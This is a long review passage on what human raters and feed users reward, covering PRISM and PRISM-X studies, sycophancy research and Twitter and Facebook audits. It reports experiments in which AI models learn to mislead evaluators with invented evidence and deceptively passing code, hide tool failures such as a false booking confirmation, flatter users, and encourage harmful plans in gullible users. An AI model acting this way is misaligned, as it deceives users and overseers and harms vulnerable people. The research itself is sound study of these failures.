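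### Stated priorities and ratings in PRISM

PRISM is closer to ordinary use of an assistant. Participants first used sliders to rate how important various qualities were to them, such as being factual, creative or safe. They then held up to seven conversations, some on any topic they liked and others about their values or a controversial subject. Up to four models answered the opening prompt, and participants rated every answer on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". After each conversation, they rated the best answer on the same qualities, rated how much each quality had mattered to their choice, and could add comments.

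Chen and colleagues analysed 29,347 of these ratings, from 1,396 participants. They compared only answers to the same prompt, so that differences between easy and hard questions, or between generous and strict raters, would not affect the results. They also adjusted for which model wrote the answer. Length had the strongest association with ratings, although none of the sliders covered it. An answer that was one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher out of 100. The same increase in relevance to the prompt was associated with a score 3.7 points higher, and in lists and headings 1.9 points higher, while refusals and disclaimers were associated with a score 2.1 points lower. The answers were all short, with a median of 57 words, because the PRISM team had told the models to stay under 50, so the preference for longer answers may not extend to answers of several hundred words.

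Chen and colleagues then tested whether people who said a quality was important also rewarded it more. The result depended on how they measured the quality. They first used text features, such as the number of figures and proper names per 100 words to approximate "factual and informative". On average across seven qualities, participants who gave a quality higher priority did not reliably reward the matching feature more.

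Next, the researchers replaced the text features with other participants' impressions of how factual, creative or safe each of the 21 models' answers were. This time the priorities did predict ratings. If a participant's priority for a quality was one standard deviation higher, a similar increase in a model's reputation for that quality added about 0.9 points more to her rating. The effect disappeared when they matched each priority with a reputation for the wrong quality. The sliders therefore measured more than a general liking for good models, though 0.9 points is small compared with the effect of length.

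A person who asks for factual answers is probably describing an impression, which many features of an answer can create. Longer answers seemed more factual to participants, but the density of figures and names made almost no difference. Cautious wording also had almost no effect on how safe an answer seemed. A survey about qualities can therefore show which impressions someone values, but not which features produce them. It also can't show how long that person wants answers to be, since someone who values factual answers above creative ones may like them short or long.

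Part of the difference may be due to better measurement. A model's reputation averages the views of many people, whereas a count of names and figures is a crude measure of whether an answer is factual. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that models with a good reputation for one quality tended to have one for the others.

Concrete requests were more informative about length. People whose comments in other conversations asked for shorter answers rewarded length less, though the effect was moderate. For a participant one standard deviation further towards asking for brevity, the bonus for a longer answer fell by about 0.8 points from an average of 5.6, so she would typically still have rated the longer answer higher. Requests from earlier conversations also predicted later ratings, so people were not merely commenting on the answers they had just rated. The figures are approximate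 because the software that searched the comments missed most requests, especially indirect ones such as asking for more examples.

Participants' reasons for their choices were closely related to their impressions. Someone who said she chose an answer because it was factual usually also rated it as factual. The reasons were only very weakly related to measured features such as length. This fits Nisbett and Wilson's argument, although participants reported their reasons and impressions at the same time, after the conversation, and may have adjusted one to fit the other. A developer who wants to know whether a reward model favours long answers has to measure the answers' length, because raters' explanations are unlikely to mention it.

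### How much personal data helps

Chen and colleagues also found that people differ in lasting ways, with some consistently rewarding length more than others do. But with a median of six conversations per person, the researchers could barely estimate any one person's taste. When they split a participant's conversations into two halves and measured her taste in each, the two results were almost unrelated. Simulations showed that so little data would be expected to produce this result even if the differences between people were real.

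To see how much personal data helped, the researchers first built a model of what participants like in general. It was right 65.8% of the time when predicting which of two answers to the same prompt a new participant had rated higher. The researchers then added different kinds of information about that participant.

| What the researchers changed | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
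| Added her age, country, experience with AI and similar details | −0.55 |
| Added her stated priorities, linked to text features | −0.23 |
| Added her stated priorities, linked to models' reputations | +0.02 |
| Added the tastes estimated from her other ratings | −0.02 |
| Added the requests in her comments on other conversations | +0.13 |
| Added nothing about her, but used a more flexible general model | +1.11 |

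Comments improved predictions more than any other personal data, adding one correct prediction in about 770. Improving the general model of what everyone likes added one in 90. A developer with only a few conversations from each user would probably do better to improve the general model.

Personal data helped far more in the lottery experiment, where two well-chosen problems made a visible difference. The lottery problems were similar, and people's choices depended largely on their attitudes to risk, so each choice helped predict the next. PRISM participants talked about whatever they liked, and someone's rating of a recipe is little help in predicting how they want to discuss abortion. Heavy users of an assistant may produce hundreds of conversations, and Chen and colleagues' results don't show how much could be learned from those.

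### The same people two years later

Predicting old ratings is easier than building an assistant that people prefer. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, used the original PRISM data to train new models, then invited participants back in 2025 to try them. The 530 who returned, from 52 countries, each talked to four models without knowing which was which. All four were based on versions of Meta's Llama 3.1:

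- One was the model as Meta had released it.
- One had extra training on the pooled ratings of all PRISM participants.
- One had the same kind of training but also learned a short code for each participant, which the researchers placed in front of her prompts.
- One was Meta's model with a written description of the participant added to its instructions. The description gave her demographic details, and in half of the cases also a summary of her past preferences.

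In each of four rounds, the participant typed an opening prompt, saw all four answers and picked her favourite. She continued all four conversations side by side for at least two minutes, then ranked and rated them.

| Model | Share of favourite first answers | Average rating out of 100, compared with Meta's model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on pooled and individual ratings | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Trained on pooled ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
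| As Meta released it | 22.0% | – |
| With a written description of the user | 17.7% | −3.6 |

About three quarters of the improvement in ratings came from training on everyone's data. Individual tuning added only 1.5 points and did not clearly change which model participants ranked first at the end. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding that a better general model helps more than personal data. Returning participants may have raised the same topics as before, in which case the model trained on everyone's data could already have suited them.

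Adding the written descriptions made the model less popular, partly because its answers became shorter. Kirk and colleagues tested this with small models and simple prompts, and they expect leading assistants to make better use of such descriptions. Length also explains much of the trained models' success, as their first answers were about 16% longer than those of Meta's model. The individually tuned model kept a clear lead after adjustment for length, but the advantage of the model trained on pooled ratings shrank considerably.

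### When measures disagree about the favourite

Kirk and colleagues recorded each participant's preference in several ways to check whether the measures agreed. Participants ranked and rated the models, and said how much they would pay for a weekly subscription to each. Ratings and prices produced the same favourite 72% of the time. Participants probably overstated the prices because they were hypothetical, but overstating them all equally would not change which model came first.

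The researchers also looked at two kinds of behaviour: which model a participant wrote to first after reading the opening answers, and how much she wrote to each. Behaviour and explicit judgments produced the same favourite only about 30–39% of the time. With four models, two unrelated measures would agree about 25% of the time by chance. A developer who inferred people's favourite model from how much they typed would usually be wrong.

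This is weaker evidence against engagement data in general, because participants had to talk to all four models for a set time and could not leave, as dissatisfied users normally do. People may also type more because an answer confused them. Real products can also record return visits and cancelled subscriptions.

Explicit judgments were not perfectly consistent either. Participants gave their highest rating to the model they ranked first in 69% of cases, even though they made both judgments within minutes of each other. No method can be expected to predict people's rankings much better than their own ratings do.

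Kirk and colleagues used this figure to test simulated users, which developers often use instead of people because they are cheap. They gave GPT-4o each participant's demographic details, written preferences and description of their values, then showed it the participant's four conversations. It identified the participant's favourite model 40% of the time. It was much better at predicting how popular the models were overall, although it reversed the order of the top two. When GPT-4o played the user and held the conversations itself, it matched the participant's favourite 32% of the time, and it ranked the model listed first as best six times as often as the one listed last. What people had written about themselves was therefore a poor guide to their individual judgments, even when GPT-4o could read the conversations they were judging.

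### Stable statements, sycophantic models

People's written preferences hardly changed over the two years, even though the share of returning participants who used language models daily rose from 5% to 32%. Kirk and colleagues showed returning participants the statements they had written in 2023 about how an AI system should behave, and 92% agreed that their statement still reflected their preferences. Just under half edited the text, mostly in small ways. The 92% figure might have been lower if participants had written new statements, since it is easy to agree with one's own words. General statements also leave a lot open. Someone can want honest, balanced answers for years and still change their mind from one day to the next about whether a particular answer is balanced.

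Training on ratings changed the models in ways that few people are likely to ask for. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score the conversations for several traits on a scale from 1 to 10. The two trained models scored 0.5 points higher than the others on sycophancy and 0.6 points higher on acting like a friend, for example by claiming to share the user's experiences. They also scored about 0.5 points higher on specificity. Participants rated conversations higher when they showed more of each trait, even after the researchers adjusted for length.

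Each extra point of specificity was associated with a rating 4.9 points higher, and each extra point of sycophancy with a rating 2.3 points higher. Multiplying these figures by how much each trait changed in the trained models gives a rough estimate that greater specificity added about two points to their ratings and greater sycophancy about one. The estimate rests on correlations, but it suggests that participants liked the trained models more for giving concrete, tailored answers than for flattering them. Developers can't easily separate the two traits because the same ratings reward both.

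Sycophancy also tended to build up within a conversation. When a model became more flattering, the participant's next message was slightly more agreeable, and when she became more agreeable, the model flattered her more. A participant who gives a rating at the end is rating the result of this process, as with Bob in Carroll and colleagues' example.

None of these experiments measured whether people were better off in the long run. Ellis and Huang's participants finished in about half an hour. PRISM-X spans two years, but participants rated conversations they had just had. Nobody asked them weeks later whether the advice had worked, so a flattering answer that led to a bad decision would have counted as a success. Kirk and colleagues make the same point about their own results and warn that training on immediate judgments may reinforce behaviour that serves people badly over time.

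### Which data people are willing to give

How users feel about each kind of data matters, as well as how accurate it is. Kirk and colleagues asked participants how useful and comfortable they found different ways of personalising an assistant, and how much control they felt each gave them. On average, participants gave 74 out of 100 to methods that rely on what users deliberately tell the system, such as stated preferences and ratings of answers, and 53 to methods that infer preferences without asking. They were least willing to have an assistant use their physiological responses or psychological traits. They saw the value of using chat history but felt it gave them less control.

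These attitudes are also stated preferences. People who return to a study that mostly involves rating answers may like giving ratings more than most users do. Chen and colleagues cite reviews of privacy research in which people's stated concerns often differ from their behaviour. Someone who objects to an assistant learning from her chat history may still leave the feature on, particularly if it is the default.

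## Experiments on what raters reward in AI answers

Most of the judgments used to train assistants are as immediate as the ratings in PRISM-X, and they can fail to measure what an answer is worth to the person who asked. Raters may reward features that have little to do with that worth, such as a confident tone. They may also be unable to see what matters, because it is hidden or takes too long to check. Training can then push a model towards answers that exploit these weaknesses, so that a small error in the ratings becomes a large one in the assistant.

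### Confidence and length

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowdworkers to score answers from 1 to 5 for overall quality, and another group to mark ten kinds of error in the same answers. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most, much more than factual errors or misreporting the prompt's contents did.

The researchers then used hidden instructions to make models answer either very confidently or very cautiously. They checked 300 answers themselves for each kind of error and compared the results with the crowdworkers' marks. The crowdworkers missed some factual errors in every style of answer, but they missed more in the confident ones. The researchers found fewer factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, but the crowdworkers marked more. Perceived confidence correlated with quality scores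 at 0.68, although Hosking and colleagues point out that good answers may simply seem more confident. The researchers knew what they were testing when they checked the answers, so the exact size of the gap between their results and the crowdworkers' is uncertain.

Crowdworkers also seem to form an overall impression of an answer first, then judge its details to fit that impression. When the researchers paired an answer with the wrong question, crowdworkers marked it as less factual, even though they had been instructed to judge facts independently of the question.

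Length was the feature most strongly associated with ratings in PRISM, and recent studies of more specialised answers find a similar pattern. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) reports that the clinical answers that won comparisons were systematically longer. Answers that did well also tended to score worse on the criteria most important for safety, whether the case description was short or long.

It is hard to tell whether raters like length itself or what the extra words contain. *JudgmentBench* (2026) used pairs of answers in which one was meant to be better. Always picking the longer answer would have identified the better one 99.3% of the time. Human raters picked the better answer only 66.9% of the time, so they were clearly not just choosing by length. The researchers later produced longer versions of the worse answers and asked the same people to judge again. They warn that even this doesn't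 isolate length, because a longer version may include more useful analysis.

### Agreement with the user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested whether raters favour answers that agree with the user. They used 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful answer. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic. A statistical model using these features predicted the crowdworkers' choices 71.3% of the time. Matching the user's beliefs was among the most predictive features, but no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Truthful answers were also more likely to be chosen, other things being equal.

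The researchers then tested answers to 266 common misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. The bare correction explained nothing, so the reward model may have been rewarding detail as much as agreement. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still won 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also preferred the explained corrections overall, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They did not hold the misconceptions themselves and could not look anything up. Each sycophantic answer was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts, so these figures show that such answers can mislead raters, but not how often raters encounter them.

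Agreeing with a user is often right, so a general preference for agreement is hard to interpret. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore took account of whether the user's claim was valid. They used a language model to judge whether each claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it, after checking that its judgements matched people's about 92% of the time. They analysed three datasets: the Anthropic data; votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two models; and Community Alignment, in which annotators in five countries chose among four answers.

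| Dataset | Preferred answer agreed more | Both agreed equally | Preferred answer agreed less | Gap | Gap when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

The gaps are in percentage points. Most are modest, and many of the larger ones are for claims that deserved agreement. The last column is more worrying for anyone who trains on Chatbot Arena. When the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter, Chatbot Arena's visitors strongly favoured agreement, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured pushback. The datasets differ in who the raters were, what they were asked to do and which answers they saw, so the comparison doesn't show which of these differences matters.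 Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that even deserved agreement could cause trouble, because a model might learn that agreeing is rewarded in general.

### Advice that people like and that changes their minds

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran two randomised experiments about personal conflicts, measuring how sycophantic advice affects people as well as how they rate it.

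In one experiment, 804 people each read about a quarrel and imagined being the person who had posted about it. The four quarrels came from a Reddit forum where readers vote on who is at fault. Those readers had blamed the poster in all four, but GPT-4o had not. Participants then read an AI answer that either took the poster's side or agreed with the Reddit readers.

In the other experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers instructed the model to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified for half of the participants, and as unreasonable and unjustified for the rest. Participants in both experiments then rated how right they had been and how good the AI's answers were. They also said whether they should apologise, do something to make things better or change their own behaviour, and the researchers combined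 these answers into a measure of willingness to repair the relationship.

| Effect of the sycophantic AI, compared with the other version | Imagined quarrel | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the answers | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the AI's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in the AI's morals | +6% | +9% |
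| Stated likelihood of using it again for similar questions | +13% | +13% |

On the seven-point scales, people discussing their own conflict rated themselves about one point more in the right after the sycophantic conversation, and about half a point less willing to make repairs. A developer who saw only the quality ratings, or only people's answers about whether they would come back, would have concluded that the sycophantic version was better. Participants seemed not to notice the flattery. They described the sycophantic AI as objective or fair about as often as other participants described the critical one that way. The sycophantic AI may have influenced people partly because it mentioned the other person and their point of view less often.

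These results are harder to interpret because the comparison was with a critical AI that treated everyone as unjustified, which may have made some people too apologetic. Nobody established who was at fault in the participants' own conflicts. An outside group had already judged the imagined quarrels, so those are better evidence that the sycophantic answers misled people. Both experiments measured intentions straight after the conversation, so they don't show whether anyone apologised. The version that Cheng and colleagues (2026) published in *Science* adds a third experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 participants, and reports that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

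A later trial also included an ordinary chatbot. The Korean article *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* ("People are the ones choosing AI that agrees with them"; Lee, 2026) reports that Braden Hall and William Hart had 438 people each discuss a relationship problem with one of three chatbots. One validated their views, one challenged them, and one was a popular model with no special instructions. People liked the validating chatbot more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt that they had learned more, and wrote longer and more developed replies. The ordinary model's effects were close to those of the validating one. Ratings of enjoyment would therefore have favoured a different chatbot from ratings of learning, though people's sense of how much they learned is also only an impression.

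### Failures that raters cannot see

Many assistants now search the web or run programs out of the user's sight, so someone rating the result may not know what went wrong. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, call this partial observability and show how it can lead raters to reward an assistant for hiding an error.

In one example, an agent installs a graphics driver, which is worth 1 point to the user. It can then try to install a second program, CUDA, which adds 10 points if it succeeds and subtracts 5 if it fails. The agent can also suppress error messages. The user dislikes this, so suppose that a hidden failure subtracts 1 point more than an admitted one. She rates the agent from a log, and a hidden failure leaves the same log as stopping after the driver. When the log shows only the driver, she considers the two explanations equally likely.

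| What happened | What the log shows | True value | Value the user expects from the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both installed | Two successes | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA failed, error shown | Driver installed, then an error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | Driver installed | −5 | −2 |
| Agent stopped after the driver | Driver installed | 1 | −2 |

The hidden failure is the worst outcome of the four, but it looks 2 points better than the admitted one. Under the Bradley-Terry rule with β = 1, the user would choose it over the admitted failure 88% of the time. If *p* is the probability she gives to a hidden failure and *r* is the extra cost of hiding one, the short log looks to her like

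1 − *p* × (5 + *r*)

Hiding gets a better rating than admitting when this is more than −4, which happens when *p* is below 5/(5 + *r*). Here *r* is 1, so hiding gets the better rating unless she is at least 83% sure that a short log concealed a failure.

A more suspicious user can underrate good behaviour. An agent that sensibly stopped after installing the driver was worth 1 point, but she rates it as if it were worth −2. Agents trained on her ratings would learn to take needless risks or show off their work. In another of the paper's examples, the agent switches on long logs that the user doesn't want, just to prove that an installation succeeded. Lang and colleagues prove that when ratings based on a partial view favour the wrong behaviour over the best one, the agent will make its results look better than they are, give up too much of what the user values to prove that they are good,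 or both. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same log.

A developer who knew exactly what raters believed could correct for this. In four small simulations, the correction led to the best behaviour three times, though one of those was by luck. Real raters' beliefs are much harder to specify. Even knowing them exactly isn't always enough, because different preferences can sometimes produce the same ratings.

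### Wrong answers that become more convincing

Raters can also miss errors if they have too little time to check. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this by having people judge the output of models before and after RLHF. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

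The researchers trained one question-answering model using a general reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes, and another using a reward model built from people's verdicts on similar arguments. They had too few human verdicts to train a reward model for programming, so they imitated how the students checked programs by rewarding the programming model for writing programs that passed the two simplest tests.

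| Training | Evaluators' error rate before | After | Wrong outputs they approved before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of outputs that evaluators approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, although the models were hardly more accurate. When training used the task-specific reward model, evaluators judged the answers less accurately than random guessing would have.

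The trained models produced more believable invented evidence and more consistent arguments for wrong answers. Their programs were harder to read, so the students relied more on running tests, which the faulty programs often passed. One faulty program passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but an evaluator could easily find its mistake. The evaluators spent at least as much time on the trained models' outputs, so less effort doesn't explain the results.

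The models were small and are now old, and the tasks were hard for the time allowed. Stronger models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to spot. The models were trained with ordinary methods and never told to deceive anyone, so the experiment is good evidence that approval can rise without the work improving.

### Training on users' approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what would happen if developers trained a model directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They began with a small Llama 3 model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave each conversation positive or negative feedback. The researchers then updated the model on that feedback, collected new conversations and repeated the process.

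Within a few rounds, the model learned to do whatever these users rewarded:

- When users talked about a temptation such as taking drugs, it encouraged them and stopped mentioning the risks.
- When its booking tool failed, it claimed that the booking had succeeded, since users couldn't see the error.
- When users were unsure about doing something harmful for the first time, it left out the drawbacks.
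- When users asked about politics, it agreed even with extreme views.

The booking assistant behaves just like the agent in Lang and colleagues' example, because admitting the failure earned worse feedback than hiding it.

Few real users would reward encouragement to take drugs, so the researchers also trained a model with simulated users of whom only 2% gave positive feedback to harmful encouragement. Descriptions of these users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to recognise them and encouraged their harmful plans, while still giving the other 98% appropriate advice. This earns the most approval because each group gets the answers it rewards. The model did not differ from the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. A developer who looked only at average behaviour would probably miss the problem too.

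Paid raters are less exposed to this kind of targeting, because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer. It can learn what works on raters in general, as Wen and colleagues' models did, but can't pick out the gullible ones. The risk grows if raters write their own conversations, since they may reveal something about themselves.

These results depend heavily on how the simulated users behaved. Williams and colleagues did not use real people because of the cost and the ethical problems. They designed the simulated feedback to be exploitable, and most conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. They call one setting unrealistic because users who chose the harmful action always had a good experience. Real users might notice a false booking confirmation within minutes and never come back. The experiment shows what training can do if some users reward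 harmful answers, but not how many users do. The closest evidence from a deployed product comes from OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025.

### How much sycophancy comes from ratings

Training on ratings does not account for all of an assistant's sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, at each stage of training to see whether they abandoned correct answers under pressure, echoed users' opinions and flattered people who asked for advice. Before preference training, when the models had learned only from ordinary text and example answers, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of their scores afterwards. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The example answers may have come from models trained on human ratings,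 in which case ratings could still be an indirect cause.

The theory in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* helps explain why results vary. As *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises it, the direction of change depends on how agreement correlates with reward in the answers the model already gives. If its agreeable answers score higher on average, training will at first make it more agreeable. The same reward model could therefore increase sycophancy in one assistant and reduce it in another. In PRISM-X, training on ratings made the models more sycophantic.

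Information about the user can affect sycophancy more than preference training did in these tests. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user just before the question increased unwarranted agreement by 7 percentage points on average across 14 models. Changing the ratings alone would not remove that source of sycophancy.

### Which remedies help

The best-supported remedy is to replace the rater's verdict with a check on the outcome. When Wen and colleagues rewarded their models for being correct, the models became more accurate, and evaluators were much less likely to approve their wrong outputs. This works for programs and for questions with known answers, but advice about a quarrel can't be tested this way. It also doesn't prevent sycophancy on other kinds of questions. OLMo 3, one of the models that Yang and colleagues studied, sided with the user on 81.8% of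 opinion questions before a final stage of training on checkable tasks and on 93.5% after it. Personal advice could be rated in hindsight, so that raters can take outcomes into account.

Clearer instructions help, at least when the rater is a reward model. When Sharma and colleagues put a request for truthful answers at the start of each conversation that the Claude 2 reward model scored, it selected less sycophantic answers. For the misconceptions, though, the gain was small compared with what a perfect judge could achieve. On the hardest ones, the ordinary reward model picked a sycophantic answer from thousands of candidates about 75% of the time. A judge that always preferred the truth would have done so only about 25% of the time, when no truthful answer was available. Human raters may respond to better instructions too, as the low figures for Community Alignment suggest, but testing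 this would require an experiment that gives similar people different instructions.

Written principles can increase or reduce unwarranted agreement, depending on their content. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model using an AI judge whose criteria stressed values such as empathy and social harmony. The model's rate of unwarranted agreement was about 3 percentage points higher than with criteria that played these values down. They had picked values likely to increase it, and randomly chosen values raised it in some cases and lowered it in others. Principles can also favour length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a study in which criteria that rewarded including something in the answer carried 90.2% of the weight, and longer answers met more of them.

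Removing a bias directly can also have side effects. In the same paper, two corrections for length weakened the link between length and reward, but also made the reward model worse at predicting preferences overall. They more than doubled its failures on prompts where people had good reason to want a longer answer, or at least said they preferred one.

Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, and in one version gave it a written set of principles. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked reliably. The booking assistant stopped lying about successful bookings and instead learned to talk users out of travelling. Adding ordinary safety data did little to protect the simulated therapy users, even when it made up 75% of the training data, though it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests.

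AI assistance for human raters has the weakest support here. In an example from *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), three unassisted raters correctly answered a yes-or-no question about a trade. Three others, who saw an AI's arguments for both answers, all got it wrong and were less confident than the unassisted group. The researchers chose this example to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often assistance hurts. Wen and colleagues note that most studies of such assistance had not tested it on subtle, misleading errors.

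Hosking and colleagues suggest using trained and well-paid raters. They didn't test this, though their own careful checks found errors that crowdworkers had missed. But Wen and colleagues' evaluators had relevant experience and a financial incentive to be accurate, and the trained models still misled them. The correct answers to the passage questions came from people who had no time limit, so a developer who hires experts probably also needs to give them longer than three minutes.

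## Audits and field experiments on feeds and recommendations

Unlike the raters in those experiments, who judged whatever the researchers gave them, people using a feed decide for themselves when to open it, what to look at and when to stop. The platform has often been learning from their behaviour for years. Researchers have three main ways to find out whether a feed like this gives people what they want.

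| Method | What researchers do | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | Record what a live algorithm picks for real users, and often ask them about each item | How its picks differ from those of another rule, and whether users say they want them | What months of seeing those picks does to people |
| Platform test | The company gives random groups of users different versions | What a change does to use and retention, sometimes over years | Whether users are better off, and what happens when everyone's feed changes |
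| Browser-extension trial | Volunteers install software that rearranges their feed | What a new ranking does to use and attitudes, without the platform's cooperation | What happens on phones, and among people who would never install it |

### Twitter's ranking and what its users said they wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) audited Twitter (now X) in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. They recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension copied the first ten tweets in each participant's engagement-ranked feed, covering the screen while it did so. The researchers also fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts the participant followed. This chronological feed reflects the participant's choice of accounts but not Twitter's ranking.

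Participants then went through both sets of tweets, mixed together in random order. For each one, they said whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter, and described the author's emotions and their own. If it was political, they also said whether it was hostile to a political group and how the tweet made them feel about each side. The table gives the differences between the ranked and chronological feeds in standard deviations.

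| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 | – |
| Hostility towards a political group | – | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | – | −0.17 |

A difference of 0.06 standard deviations is tiny. If the answers followed a bell curve, a random tweet from the ranked feed would score higher than a random one from the chronological feed about 52% of the time. Among political tweets, the one from the chronological feed would score higher about 55% of the time.

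The audit suggests that users barely prefer the ranked feed overall and like its choice of political tweets less than the chronological feed's, but a developer who looked only at usage would conclude that they strongly prefer the ranked feed. Twitter had kept one group of users on a chronological feed since 2016, and that group saw about 38% fewer tweets a day than other users, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues collected.

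People may want to read angry tweets about things that matter to them, so the extra anger alone doesn't show that anything has gone wrong. It is more worrying that participants wanted the political tweets less. They may have been reluctant to tell researchers that they enjoy political fights, but that would not explain why they also said the tweets made them feel angrier.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed that ranked tweets by stated preference. They scored each answer as 1 for yes, 0 for indifferent and −1 for no, and picked the ten highest-scoring of each participant's roughly twenty tweets, breaking ties at random. This feed had less anger, sadness and anxiety than Twitter's, and more happiness. Its political tweets were less partisan and less hostile.

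Nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from showing fewer tweets by the other side. Attacks on the participant's own side became rarer, but attacks on the other side were about as common as before. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell a lot and participants saw no more of their own side than in the other feeds. Ties are common because there are only three possible scores, so the tie-breaking rule has a large influence. The researchers chose that rule, and the answers participants gave don't show that the participants would have chosen it.

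The simulation used participants' real answers, whereas a platform would usually have to predict them, often with little accuracy. On the other hand, the researchers could choose from only about twenty tweets per person, half of which Twitter had picked for engagement. A platform with millions of tweets might find civil ones from the other side that a user would welcome.

The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter's users in general. The algorithm also influenced the chronological feed, because people tend to follow accounts that the ranked feed has shown them. In April 2023 the algorithm combined predictions of ten kinds of engagement, but X's documentation of May 2026 lists fifteen. The audit is good evidence that ranking by engagement can diverge from what users say they want, but its figures may not hold for X today.

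### Quick and careful choices on Facebook

Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, studied whether an algorithm that learns from people's quick choices can learn a bias towards their own group that they don't want. People tend to favour members of their own group more when they choose without thinking.

They first tested this in an online experiment, asking 981 Americans to choose four films from recommendations by strangers. They randomly assigned names to the recommendations to suggest each recommender's race and gender. Some participants had five minutes, a warning that this wasn't long, and a clock that counted down in milliseconds. The others had fifteen minutes and a less stressful clock.

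Rushed participants were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose a film when the recommender belonged to their own group, compared with 1.4 points for participants who weren't rushed. The researchers then trained one ranking algorithm on the rushed choices and another on the unrushed choices. The first ranked own-group recommendations 2.7 places higher than other recommendations, and the second ranked them about one place higher.

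A second experiment, with 753 white men, found no clear own-group preference in either rushed or unrushed choices. The algorithms trained on those choices still ranked the participants' own group higher, by 3.3 places for rushed choices and 1.9 for unrushed ones. An algorithm pools many similar choices, so it can turn a difference too small to detect among individual choices into a consistent gap in the ranking. It could do the same with a chance difference, so the second experiment is weaker support for the theory.

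Agan and colleagues then audited two parts of Facebook. People scroll through the News Feed quickly, but say they think harder about whom to add from People You May Know, which suggests new friends. In the United States, 662 users shared their screens on a video call and rated their friends' posts from 1 ("can skip") to 7 (definitely want to see). Among posts that users rated equally, Facebook ranked those by people of the user's own race 1.19 places higher on average. In India, where the researchers compared Hindus and Muslims, the gap among 200 users was 1.11 places. They found no clear gap in friend suggestions in either country.

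For 104 of the Americans, the researchers also recorded the last ten posts that each had reacted to or commented on.

| Posts | Share by people of the user's own race |
|---|---|
| The ten she most wanted to see | 44.7% |
| The first ten in her feed | 50.5% |
| The last ten she reacted to or commented on | 59.9% |

Facebook's feed falls between what users said they wanted and what they responded to, as one would expect if it learned partly from their responses. The bias can then reinforce itself, because users can respond only to posts they see.

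The comparison between the two Facebook algorithms is less convincing than the rest because the algorithms differ in many ways besides how fast people choose. The researchers also asked how familiar each suggested friend was rather than how much the user wanted to add them. The film experiment is therefore better evidence that rushing people causes the bias, while the audit shows that a real feed can be biased even when its users report no such preference.

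### Why the two audits disagree

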